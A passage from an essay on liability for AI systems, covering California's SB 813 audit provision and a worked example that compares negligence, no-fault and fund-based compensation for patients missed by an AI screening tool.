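The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a weaker protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the injured person rebutted this with evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of the bill's successive versions, and the presumption appears in an earlier summary but not in the final one. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed a draft that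 also offered no protection from liability.

Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, sets up a voluntary scheme in which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system has been audited under a standard identified by the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failure to meet such a standard doesn't create liability by itself. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has another year to work out the requirements for designation.

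The provision probably changes little for the courts. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, pointed out that a company could already argue that it met its duty of care by complying with a good standard. The provision also refers to an audit that took place, not one that the system passed. An audit that found a serious weakness could therefore help the injured person, especially if the company did nothing about it. If a claim depends on whether the product was defective rather than whether the company was careful, an audit will matter mainly for what it reveals about the product.

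It seems right to let courts decide how much weight an audit carries while auditing is so undeveloped. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a letter opposing a related bill, in which industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. A court can ask what an audit tested, on which patients and with how many cases, whereas under a fixed rule a superficial audit could give the same protection as a thorough one.

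### Who should bear the cost of 20 missed patients

Suppose nobody at the clinic or the supplier acted carelessly, and a late diagnosis costs each of the 20 missed patients $100,000 in treatment, lost income and suffering. The total is $2 million, or $200 for each of the 10,000 people screened. The law could leave the loss with the patients, make the supplier compensate them, or compensate them from a fund. The table leaves out legal and administrative costs.

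| Rule | Each missed patient | Supplier | Each person screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss stays with the patients | Loses $100,000 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing extra |
| The supplier pays without fault | Receives $100,000 | Pays $2 million | Pays up to $200 more if the price rises |
| A fund pays | Receives $100,000 | Pays nothing directly | Pays a $200 levy |

A pure negligence rule gives the first result. It is cheap to run and has some logic, since all 10,000 people took the same small risk for the same benefit. But most people would rather pay $200 than face a one-in-500 chance of losing $100,000, which is why they buy insurance. The rule also gives the supplier little financial reason to improve a system that is already good enough to escape blame. If the supplier spent $300,000 to halve the number of misses, patients would save $1 million, but the supplier would be $300,000 worse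 off.

If the supplier has to pay for every miss, it will make that improvement, because it would save $1 million itself. Such a rule goes further than the EU's directive, under which the patients would first have to prove a defect. It can also be very hard to find the missed patients and work out how the delay harmed them. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, partly because he would probably not have been cured anyway. If the clinic's delays had the same effect on all 20 patients, about three would die as a result. But nobody could identify those three, and under a rule like the one in *Gregg*, none of the 20 could recover damages for a lost chance of survival.

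A fund can avoid some of these problems by paying a fixed amount for every late diagnosis. Since the 1980s, the United States has run a fund for certain vaccine injuries, though most of its awards are worked out case by case. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The programme also limits lawsuits against manufacturers. The EU's directive leaves room for such funds. It mentions that some countries already compensate people for harm from medicines that weren't defective, and it allows national schemes for victims of defective products who can't get compensation from anyone liable.

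A fund with a flat levy gives the supplier no more reason to reduce errors than a negligence rule does. The levy could instead depend on each system's miss rate, so that a supplier whose system missed 10 patients per 10,000 would pay half as much as one whose system missed 20. The fund would then need to measure miss rates through independent follow-up, because a supplier that did not look for its misses would otherwise appear to have few.

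Whichever rule lawmakers choose, they should be careful about applying it only to AI. The clinic's radiologist, working alone, would miss 40 patients. Suppose 4 of those misses involve carelessness and the clinic pays only for those, a total of $400,000. If every miss by the system required compensation, replacing the radiologist would halve the number of missed patients but raise the bill to $2 million, so a clinic that wanted to save money would keep the radiologist. If the same no-fault rule covered both, the radiologist's misses would cost $4 million and the system's $2 million, so the cheaper choice would also miss fewer patients.
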